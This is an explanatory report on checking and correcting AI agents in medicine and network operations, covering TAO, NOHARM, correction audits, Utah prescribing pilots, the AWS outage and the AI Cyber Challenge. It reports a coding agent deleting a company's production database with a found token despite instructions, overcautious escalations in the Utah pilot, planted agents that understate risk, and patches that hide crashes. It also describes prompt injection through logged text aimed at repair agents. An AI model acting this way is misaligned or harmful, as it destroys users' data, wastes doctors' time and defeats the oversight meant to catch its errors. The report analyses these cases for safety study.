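An external test is the best choice when software can run the work or compare it with a trusted record. It does not share the model's blind spots, and it can block an action without a model's approval. But it catches only what its designers thought to test, which can leave out a lot, as the 25 consistent fabrications show.

A different model is useful for checking what remains if it is good at the task and misses different errors from the first model. Developers should test for both on examples with known faults, since switching brands guarantees neither. When drafts are mostly right, the reviewer should report problems instead of rewriting the work. If a model's errors are random, taking a vote among several of its own answers may be enough.

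A coordinator is useful when agents can work on separate parts of a task and a single agent often fails at the whole task. For a short sequence of dependent steps, a single agent with an external test is likely to be cheaper and more reliable.

All these checks are safer to rely on for a draft than for an action that has already taken effect. A developer can discard a bad rewrite, but an agent that changes a patient's treatment or reconfigures a live network may do harm before a reviewer reads its reasoning. The check has to come before such actions, as it does with a surgical robot's cuts, and a reviewer's approval should not be enough to lift a hard limit.

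## Clinical AI agents that review and correct decisions

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that passes difficult medical cases upwards, much as a nurse can call a doctor and the doctor can call a specialist. The system, TAO, rates the risk in a case and recommends what to do. It doesn't treat anyone, so its corrections are only advice.

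### How a case moves up

A recruiter agent reads the case and lists the experts needed, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist. Each expert is a language model that has been told which role to play. A router assigns each expert to one of three tiers. The first tier has up to three agents and screens for obvious risks. The second has up to two and reviews the case within a specialty. The third has at most one and resolves whatever is still unclear.

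Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning, and a yes or no on whether the case should go to the next tier. One yes is enough to propose the case to that tier, which can accept it or send it back with feedback. The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases proposed to it, and the third accepted 70.1%. Once a case stops moving between tiers, a separate agent reads all the opinions and makes the final decision. It is instructed to weigh the opinions rather than average them, so it can side with a lower tier against a higher one.

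The router sets the team at the start. If the first tier finds that the case needs a kidney specialist and the recruiter did not pick one, TAO can't add one.

TAO can also ask for a human doctor. Surprisingly, its agents tended to be more confident when they asked for one than when they did not. Most of the requests they made with the highest confidence were for cases they had rated high or critical risk. This fits the threshold rule for intervening, because a mistake in such a case could kill the patient.

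### Benchmarks, missing tiers and bad agents

Kim and colleagues tested TAO on five benchmarks, using three models. TAO's best result was higher than every other method's best result on four of the benchmarks. The exception was MedSafetyBench, which tests whether a system refuses unethical medical requests. TAO's largest lead was 8.2 percentage points, on prompts that clinicians had written to provoke bad answers.

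Some of TAO's other leads are too small to mean much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 92.0% on multiple-choice questions about health and safety, against 91.3% for the next best method, and both results varied by about two points. Its lead on triage, where the system decides whom to treat first, was more convincing, at 62.0% against 57.1%. TAO was also slower and more expensive. In one comparison, it took about 19 seconds per case and cost about six times as much as asking the model once.

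Removing the first tier reduced safety most, and removing the third reduced it least. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first tier has three agents and the third has one. But another experiment also suggests that the first tier matters most. Putting the strongest models there was nearly as safe as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there was less safe. If the first tier wrongly classifies a case as harmless, the case never reaches the later tiers, so better models there cannot correct the mistake.

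The researchers also planted agents with instructions to rate risks as low, make excuses for doing little and resist escalation. TAO became less safe as the proportion of these agents grew, but stayed safer than two rival systems. The escalation rule may help to explain this, since one honest agent can propose a case to the next tier even if the others object, though a planted agent in that tier could still refuse it. The test covered only planted agents that react too little. An agent that escalated every case would use up the time of the doctors TAO calls on.

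Finally, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios. TAO got 8 right (40%) alone and 12 right (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% by themselves. The feedback corrected four answers and spoiled none. This is encouraging, but all four changes would be corrections one time in 16 even if feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it. The doctors agreed moderately well about whether each case needed human oversight. They barely agreed on whether TAO's final recommendations were appropriate, and did not agree at all on how well it had handled safety risks.

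### What question-answering leaves out

These benchmarks score a system's answer to each question, but in practice a patient's condition changes after the first answer, and a treatment given on Monday limits what is safe on Tuesday. Multiple-choice questions list the options, so they can't measure whether a system would have thought of the right test by itself. The triage benchmark scores whether an answer matches a chosen ethical principle, such as fairness, not whether the patient would do well.

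Kim and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that TAO still needs testing in real clinical work, with patient records and live data, and that its agents may make correlated errors if they share an underlying model, as other teams of language models do.

### NOHARM and the danger of leaving things out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure harm directly. They based 100 cases on questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists electronically, then made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. For the original cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale. A system could err by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three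 physicians gave the action the most extreme score.

Across 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical references, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so withholding advice isn't automatically safe. Every system did better, but that is a low standard because a patient without an AI system usually still has a doctor. The 37% comes from outpatient questions and would probably be higher in an emergency department.

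The proportion of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because the grading software often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Even so, omissions are hard to catch for any reviewer that looks for mistakes in the text, because a plan with a missing test can look sensible.

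### Teams of models

Wu and colleagues then tested whether other models could correct the advice. They tried self-review, chains in which one model revises another's answer, and ensembles in which a final model combines several independent answers. They scored the results with a version of F1 that rewards recommending the right actions and avoiding the wrong ones. It counts a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one.

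The gains from using a team of models depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a badly ordered team could do worse than one good model working alone. With the same final reviewer and team size, scores were 2.6 points higher on average when the reviewer checked another model's work instead of its own. The choice of final reviewer had a larger effect. A hospital with one strong model and two weak ones should therefore have the strong one review last.

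That is nearly the opposite of TAO, which works best with its strongest models in the first tier. The difference makes sense because a NOHARM chain passes every case to the final reviewer, while TAO's upper tiers receive only the cases that the lower tiers send them.

People are also imperfect reviewers. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but scored below many AI systems alone. They often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. Plans that included all its suggestions would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI as they used it.

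### The right diagnosis by an unsafe route

NOHARM scores one piece of advice at a time, so it can't show what happens after a correction. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases step by step: 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology ward, 96 to an American one and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each checkpoint, typically a day with new test results, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It then had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

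A language model judged every decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 replays, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below come from these human ratings. Clinicians called a decision potentially unsafe if what it recommended or left out could credibly lead to significant harm. No patient received the advice, so the percentages are not injury rates.

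When systems reached an acceptable final diagnosis, they had made at least one potentially unsafe decision along the way in 55.2% of the Chinese admissions, 76.2% of the American admissions and 39.6% of the teaching cases. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese admissions, made such a decision on the way to 35.2% of those diagnoses. As in NOHARM, the most common failure was omission, here of urgent actions.

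Longer cases give a system more chances to go wrong, so the 55.2% figure makes a typical decision look worse than it is. On the Chinese ward, 23% to 29% of individual decisions were potentially unsafe, and the rate was highest at the last checkpoint before discharge. Errors at that point are risky because no one monitors the patient's heart rhythm at home.

Giving a system the whole record at once conceals this problem. When Chen and colleagues did so, the proportion of acceptable final diagnoses hardly changed. But in 51.2% of the decisions before the final one, according to the model judge, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. A benchmark that provides the complete chart may therefore reward systems for using information that was unavailable at the time of the decision.

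Built-in review did not remove the unsafe decisions. The researchers also ran a workflow in which three specialist agents made proposals, a critic listed their errors and a lead agent decided. On the Chinese ward, the workflow using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.2% of its acceptable diagnoses by an unsafe route, as scored by the model judge, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. With the weaker Gemma model, the figures were 85.7% for the workflow and 91.4% for Gemma alone. The workflow ran on only half the cases, so neither difference is good evidence that the critic helped or hurt.

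### Branching a case at its first error

To test corrections, Chen and colleagues found the first decision in each replay that the model judge considered unacceptable, potentially unsafe or based on a false claim. They froze everything up to that point and continued the case in four ways:

- The system got no feedback.
- It got a bare rejection, telling it that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
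- It got a structured correction, which described the problem, gave the right action and the reason for it, listed acceptable next steps and withdrew any false facts.
- It got the same correction written as ordinary prose.

Each branch ran for two more checkpoints with the same new evidence. Because the branches share a history, differences between them should come from the feedback or chance. Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which feedback each branch had received.

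| Feedback | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection, with no explanation of what was wrong, rarely enabled the system to find the error. Corrections written in prose resolved 72.6% of errors, so what mattered was the content of the correction, not its format. This is a problem for any safeguard that only lets a doctor reject the system's output.

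The second column includes only problems unrelated to the original error, which were more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection. The difference is 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so it could be quite small. It appeared in all three sets of cases but was only 6 points in the teaching cases.

At the first checkpoint after a structured correction, 56.0% of cases had fully recovered, meaning that the error was gone and the new decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe. By the second checkpoint, only 39.6% of all cases had recovered and stayed free of new unsafe problems. A safeguard that checked only at the first checkpoint would have missed the new problems in the other 16.4%.

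### Who wrote the corrections

A language model wrote the corrections using the faulty decision, the judge's description of what was wrong and the evidence available at the time of the error. The researchers then screened the corrections against later evidence. Clinicians rated 72% of them as valid and judged that 9% introduced a new risk.

The results therefore show what happens when one model corrects another, and a good cardiologist might do better. But the model had help that no reviewer on a ward would have, because the judge that described the errors had access to each patient's final diagnosis.

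### Why a successful correction can lead to new harm

Much of the new harm would have happened anyway, because a patient's condition changes and each checkpoint is another opportunity for a mistake. Even with no feedback, a new unsafe problem followed 16.0% of the time, more than half the rate after a structured correction.

Bad corrections could explain some of the 10.5-point gap between structured corrections and bare rejections. Chen and colleagues largely dismiss this explanation because only 9% of corrections introduced a risk. But if every one of those risky corrections led to a new unsafe decision that would not otherwise have happened, they would account for most of the gap. That assumption is extreme, and the true contribution is probably much smaller. Comparing the rate of new problems after risky and safe corrections would show how much they contribute.

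Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that corrections become outdated. For example, a correction on Monday might tell the system to treat a suspected heart attack, and a test on Tuesday might rule one out. A system that still follows Monday's correction after the test makes a new error. In support of this explanation, 21% of the new problems after structured corrections were claims that the current evidence did not back up, compared with 13% after bare rejections.

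Those percentages give a rough estimate of how much staleness explains. Taking 21% of 30.2 gives about 6.3 new problems per 100 structured corrections, and 13% of 19.7 gives about 2.6 per 100 rejections. The difference is 3.8, a little over a third of the gap. Staleness probably explains only part of the gap, since not every unsupported claim comes from a stale correction. But the estimate misses any omissions or wrong treatments that old advice may have caused.

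A correction may also make an agent settle on a diagnosis too early. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated a doctor agent talking to a patient and a specialist, and inserted hints when its diagnosis was shifting most. A correct hint about the type of illness raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, and adding a reason raised it to 60%. But the doctor agent also tended to decide sooner, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Wrong hints lowered accuracy to 48%. The accuracy differences amount to only a few cases, and another model wrote the hints, but the behaviour would fit the audit, because an agent that has just been given an authoritative explanation has less reason to look for a second problem.

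Another possibility is that structured corrections lead the system to take more actions. After a bare rejection, it mostly keeps its old plan, whereas a detailed correction may lead it to order tests and start drugs, any of which could be a mistake. Counting the recommendations in each branch would test this.

New problems may also be harder to notice when the old one is still there. If so, raters should have found few new problems in the cases that structured corrections failed to repair. Chen and colleagues report that 21.4% of all cases were repaired and then developed a new problem, which leaves 8.8% with a new problem and no repair. New problems therefore appeared in about 29% of the repaired cases and 33% of the unrepaired ones. There were only about 40 unrepaired cases, but there is no sign in these figures that old errors were hiding new ones.

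### When there was no error to correct

The model judge triggered many of these corrections unnecessarily. Clinicians confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 events. Among decisions in general, the judge rated 50.0% as potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% that way. Even if the judge had caught every decision the clinicians considered unsafe, more than half of its alarms would have been false.

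The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When ten of them rated the same 50 suspected errors, their agreement on whether a decision could do serious harm was only slightly better than chance. Some of the judge's false triggers may therefore be cases on which reasonable doctors disagree.

We can still estimate whether correcting was worthwhile. On the 84 confirmed errors, structured corrections led to 36 more full recoveries and 11 more new problems per 100 than bare rejections did. If we ignore the sampling weights, the overall results imply about 10 more new problems per 100 on the 66 unconfirmed errors. If a recovery and a new problem count equally, C_avoided is 36 − 11, or 25, and C_false is 10. The system should then correct a decision when the chance of a real error is above 10/35, or 29%. Clinicians confirmed 56% of the flagged errors, so correcting was the better policy even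 though the monitor raised many false alarms.

Letting corrections expire would be better still. Software could link each correction to the test results it depends on and prompt a new review when one of them changes. Chen and colleagues suggest this approach but have not tested it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

AI systems in Utah are beginning to make real prescribing decisions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

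Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient picks a drug a doctor has already prescribed and answers questions about their health. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* explains that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. After that, the AI can renew drugs in that class by itself, but it still escalates cases when it is uncertain.

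The pilot sensibly limits the AI's authority. It covers 190 common drugs, and the AI can't change a treatment or start a new one. It also can't prescribe injectables or drugs for pain or ADHD. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports concern that people with addictions could manipulate the system, which is a threat from users rather than a fault in the system. Leaving out the most commonly abused drugs reduces that risk, but the AI still depends on patients to answer honestly.

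Utah has released five months of results for Doctronic. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

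Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six or seven that a doctor wanted to look into further, and would have escalated about nine unnecessarily. An unnecessary escalation takes a little of a doctor's time and delays the patient. A wrong renewal could be much worse, although a renewal would not necessarily have hurt the patient just because a doctor wanted another lab result. The state's AI office says it welcomes overcaution at this stage and is in no hurry to reduce it.

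The 91% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors based their decisions on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might not know about it either. A more informative test would have some doctors interview the patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and then compare the results. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that was the company's own review of a different task.

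The results also do not show how the AI performs without supervision. When Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state's AI office to suspend the pilot, the office said that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. The board objected that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment, including checks for side effects and new drug interactions.

An AI could pass the first 250 reviews and still make rare, dangerous errors. If it made such an error in 1% of renewals, it would have about an 8% chance of making none in the first 250. If a class contains many drugs, doctors may also have reviewed very few renewals of the less common ones before the AI starts to handle them alone.

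Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI system after approval without the same scrutiny. This is especially a problem for a safeguard that relies on a count of reviewed prescriptions. If Doctronic replaced its model after the 250th renewal, the doctors would have reviewed the old model's decisions, not the new one's. A major update should therefore restart the count.

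## Agents that repair and defend computer networks

Agents that run computer networks often make changes themselves, whereas most clinical agents only give advice. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a team of four language-model agents that repairs a major cloud provider's network. Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking but does not name the provider.

### One fault from alarm to rollback

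The fault in this example is invented because Malik doesn't work through an incident, but the agents handle it as the paper describes. Suppose two routers connect a building full of servers to the rest of the network. After a settings change, router A starts to lose 2% of the data it carries.

An intake agent receives the alarm, classifies the fault, and looks up router A's connections and recent history. It also decides whether the team may handle this kind of fault without a person.

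A planning agent then looks for the most likely cause and chooses a repair from a library of playbooks, which are procedures based on how engineers fixed earlier faults. In this case, it identifies the new settings as the most likely cause and plans to move traffic to router B, restore A's old settings and move the traffic back. The plan must include a condition for success, such as losses below 0.1% for half an hour, and a condition for giving up, such as B reaching 90% of its capacity.

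Before changing anything, the system estimates the plan's "blast radius", or how much could break if the repair went wrong. It checks which customers depend on router A, whether B can carry the load alone and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the blast radius is over a set limit, the system blocks the plan and calls a person.

An execution agent locks router A, saves a copy of its settings and carries out the plan, checking the result of each step. The agent can use only the tools and devices it has permission for, and can affect only a limited number of devices at once. A verification agent then tests the router and monitors whether the fault returns. If the tests fail, the system automatically restores the saved settings.

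A rollback undoes the repair but doesn't fix the original fault. If a damaged cable was causing the losses, router A will still lose 2% of its data after the rollback. But the failed repair has not added a second problem, and an engineer can take over from a known state.

Verification is probably the weakest part of the design. The verification agent compares the router's state with the outcomes the planning agent specified, so a bad repair could pass if those outcomes were badly chosen. A second agent may miss the mistake, because language models often make the same errors. Measurements of customers' traffic that neither agent had chosen would be a more independent test.

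### Levels of autonomy

Malik defines five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Name | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggest actions for people to carry out |
| 1 | Supervised | Act once a person has approved |
| 2 | Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Act without human involvement on approved kinds of fault |
| 4 | Self-improving | Revise their own procedures as well |

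To move up a level, the agents must do well for a minimum period on five measures: their success rate, the time they take, how often they act wrongly or needlessly, how often the system rolls back their work and how often people override them. If they fail too often on one kind of fault, the system automatically demotes them for that kind of fault. If failures rise across all kinds, it can return all the agents to level 0. Automatic demotion is valuable because a good record can go out of date when the network changes.

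These measures are much better at detecting common mistakes than rare disasters. If one repair in 1,000 caused a major outage, the agents would have a 61% chance of completing 500 repairs without causing an outage of that kind. Another problem at Level 4 is that agents could earn trust using one set of procedures and then write new ones. Malik tests new playbooks against historical data, but old records can't show how the network would have responded to a different repair.

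In live service, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They acted unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, and Malik reports that none of these actions affected customers. No action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

Results from a working network are useful, but Malik does not report how many incidents the agents handled or what share of all incidents were well understood. If that share was 40%, the agents resolved only a little over 36% of the total. A needless-action rate of 5% would mean 500 unnecessary changes in 10,000 cases. The speed comparison may also overstate the agents' advantage if the human figure includes harder incidents.

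### How Amazon's automation deleted a working configuration

Malik's agents lock a device before changing it, which helps prevent two repairs from interfering with each other. In October 2025, a conflict between automated programs caused a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

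Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails. Before installing a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one installed. Afterward, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just installed.

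With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the installed plan, then starts work but meets unusual delays.
2. The Planner reaches plan 150, and Enactor B quickly installs it everywhere.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its early check, finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
4. Enactor B's clean-up finds that plan 100 is very old and deletes it.

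This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in Northern Virginia. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each program followed reasonable rules, but together they had a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order. Having three Enactors protected AWS if one broke down, but also let two interfere with each other. AWS could have prevented the problem by making Enactor A compare plan numbers again at the moment of writing, or by blocking the clean-up from deleting a plan in use. The company turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans.

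### When recovery causes more trouble

DynamoDB failed at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored its addresses by 2:25 am. But the wider outage lasted until 2:20 pm, partly because other automatic systems handled the recovery badly.

The software that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the management software.

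The next problem came from health checks, which AWS uses to remove broken machines from service. New servers were starting work before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed and then passed its checks. Constantly removing and restoring equipment overloaded the health-checking system, which then began to take equipment out of service across whole data-centre zones. At 9:36 am engineers switched off this automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and stopped the connection errors.

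Suppose an application runs in three zones, each using 60% of its capacity. If a monitor removes one zone, the other two run at 90%. If it removes a second, the last would need 180% of its capacity, so the monitor can safely remove only one. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove this way. With the limit, some broken machines may stay in service, but a false trigger can no longer remove nearly all the capacity.

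Two smaller failures had similar causes. Amazon's data-analysis service, Redshift, tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but no new servers were available. The unfinished replacements made some customers' databases unusable, and AWS did not restore the last of them until 4:05 am the next day. Redshift should have confirmed that new servers were available before starting the replacements. AWS's support site could bypass its account-checking system if that system did not respond. Instead, the system returned wrong results, and the site blocked legitimate customers.

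### PocketOS and the deleted database

An agent with too much authority can also do great damage without colliding with anything. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

PocketOS's founder described the incident in a post soon afterwards (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.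 The agent deleted the volume, which held live customer data, in nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. The incident is better evidence that written instructions are not enough to prevent destructive actions, since the agent ran the deletion even though its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

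The deletion was a very poor choice under the threshold rule for intervening. Suppose a correct deletion would have saved a developer ten minutes, while a wrong one would lose 1,000 hours of work. The agent should then have deleted the volume only if it was more than 99.98% sure. Asking the developer would have been much easier than becoming that certain.

### How much data came back

Early and later accounts of the recovery differ. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* also reports a partial restoration with large gaps.

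On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the post and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway says in its own account that the customer has all its data back (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway also told ABC that it had restored the data (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

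The early reports of permanent gaps are therefore out of date. PocketOS very probably recovered what the agent deleted, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway. The restored database could not have included bookings customers made while it was offline, so PocketOS would have had to add those separately.

Crane had believed the backups were lost because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. These copies won't help after every mistake. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply said the case was very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume.

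### Permissions and delayed deletion

Crane says every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway had not made the choice clear. A token restricted to staging should have stopped the agent from reaching the live database. But a token for managing the live site's web addresses needs access to the live site, so it is safe only if it also restricts what the holder can do there.

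Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but it had not applied this safeguard to programs that sent the same command directly to its servers, so those deletions happened at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays deleting the backups.

A filter that replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe one can normally only refuse a deletion. Delaying the deletion provides a safer alternative, because the volume goes out of use but people can still restore it. Someone has to notice the loss within 48 hours, which is likely for a business's main database but less likely for an archive that people open once a year.

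### The AI Cyber Challenge

Software can also fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. DARPA tested this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the seven finalists' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, most of which contained flaws the organisers had planted.

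According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some accounts of the final give 77% and 61% because DARPA first counted 70 flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the teams patched 12.

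The average patch took 45 minutes. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task covers any success, including finding a flaw or correctly assessing a bug report, not just patching one. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. The $8,300 also includes the cost of finding flaws and of several teams working on the same ones, but not the cost of developing the systems.

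### How the organisers checked patches

A patch had to apply to the program's code, and the patched program had to build. The organisers then ran the inputs that had triggered the flaw, including those from every other team, and the patch had to stop all of them from triggering it again. This was a good rule, because a patch that blocks one harmful input may let through another that reaches the same flaw. The organisers also tested whether the program still worked correctly.

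Wrong answers cost little. The organisers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the proportion of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time kept 93.75% of its points. This encouraged experiments, but people who maintain software could waste a lot of time on a tool that is wrong half the time.

Automated checks also missed many bad patches. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested two other patching agents on the planted flaws: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a basic agent specialised in security. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Human reviewers rejected 46 (42%) of the 110 patches that passed every automated check. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. One made an image program produce the wrong colours along edges, and another stopped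 a program from releasing memory it had finished with. Newer models may write better patches, though that would not make the tests more thorough.

Patch accuracy varied widely among the competition systems. Team Atlanta, which won, scored 83.8%, while two other teams scored below 32%. Shellphish reached 100%, perhaps because its system kept feeding new inputs to each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Zhang and colleagues warn that Shellphish may also have patched easier flaws.

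Reliability mattered as much as skill in the competition. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three.

### Turning automatic defence against its owner

An attacker may be able to shut down a network without breaking into it, by triggering the network's own defences. Suppose a company locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. An attacker who knows 1,000 user names can lock all 1,000 accounts with 5,000 wrong guesses. Repeating this every half hour takes fewer than three guesses a second. The lock works as designed and stops the attacker from guessing passwords, but it also prevents the accounts' owners from logging in.

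Blocking suspicious addresses has a similar weakness. An attacker can sometimes forge traffic to look as if it comes from a shop's payment processor. If the shop's firewall automatically blocks the processor, the shop can't take payments. A chain of defensive removals can also spread a long way, as it did with Amazon's health checks, although that chain began by accident. Limiting how much a defence can shut down helps against both accidents and attacks. Slowing down login attempts usually does less harm than locking the account.

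Attackers can also falsify the data a monitor receives. An intruder who controls a server can make it report that it is healthy. A monitor that relies only on that report will miss the intrusion, so it also needs evidence from outside the server, such as records of the server's network traffic.

Language-model agents have an extra weakness because they may treat text in their data as instructions. Web servers often log text that visitors send, such as the name of their browser. An attacker could replace that name with a sentence telling a repair agent to ignore an alarm or run a harmful command. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious tool outputs and compromised environments among the ways to push an agent beyond its authority.

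Malik requires agents to produce plans in a fixed format, but a harmful plan can have the right format. Permission limits are stronger protection, because they still hold when the agent has been deceived. An attacker could also cause enough failed repairs to automatically demote every agent to level 0, then launch a larger attack. Engineers would have to handle every incident themselves. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar rush of requests during the San Francisco power cut. The company would need enough trained staff for this, even if the agents normally left them little to do.

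### Scores on incident-repair benchmarks

Recent tests suggest that agents are much better at finding faults than at repairing them. *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) tests agents that run an online service while faults keep arriving. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. The best agent scored 41.3, mostly for grouping related alarms and locating faults. It was the only agent to handle any faults from start to finish, and it managed only 1 of 57 with the model Kimi K2.5 and 2 of 59 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

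The share of faults that a simpler agent handled completely fell from 16.7% in runs with five faults to 6.7% in runs with ten and zero in the full marathon. An agent that passes a test with one fault at a time may therefore do badly in a major outage, when many things break together. Stronger models than the two tested are available, so the scores are not an upper limit on what agents can do.

Models score higher on other benchmarks, which test different work. Atomicwork (2026) reported in August that the best model completed 50.56% of 89 tasks for company IT departments, such as fixing access and network problems. Models often stopped at a plausible cause without confirming it, and left related repairs unfinished. Atomicwork sells AI systems for this kind of work.

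*ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, published by Business News This Week, gives the company's results on 49 difficult incidents from live systems. SRE-1 found the cause in 38.8% of single investigations, up from 6.9% before training. The test covered only diagnosis, and ResolveAI, which sells the model, chose the incidents.

Malik's figure of more than 90% is consistent with these scores because it applies to familiar faults for which the agents usually have a playbook. The scores suggest that the same success rate would be hard to reach on unfamiliar faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that results on 90 simulated failures differed by up to 40% depending on the kind of failure, so a network operator should check the score for each kind before letting an agent repair such failures alone.

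A repair can also pass a test while damaging something else. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) try to detect such damage in *Incident-Arena*, which has 20 tasks on real open-source applications. The applications stay under load while the agent works, and the tests check that the original fault is gone, the applications still work and their performance remains steady.

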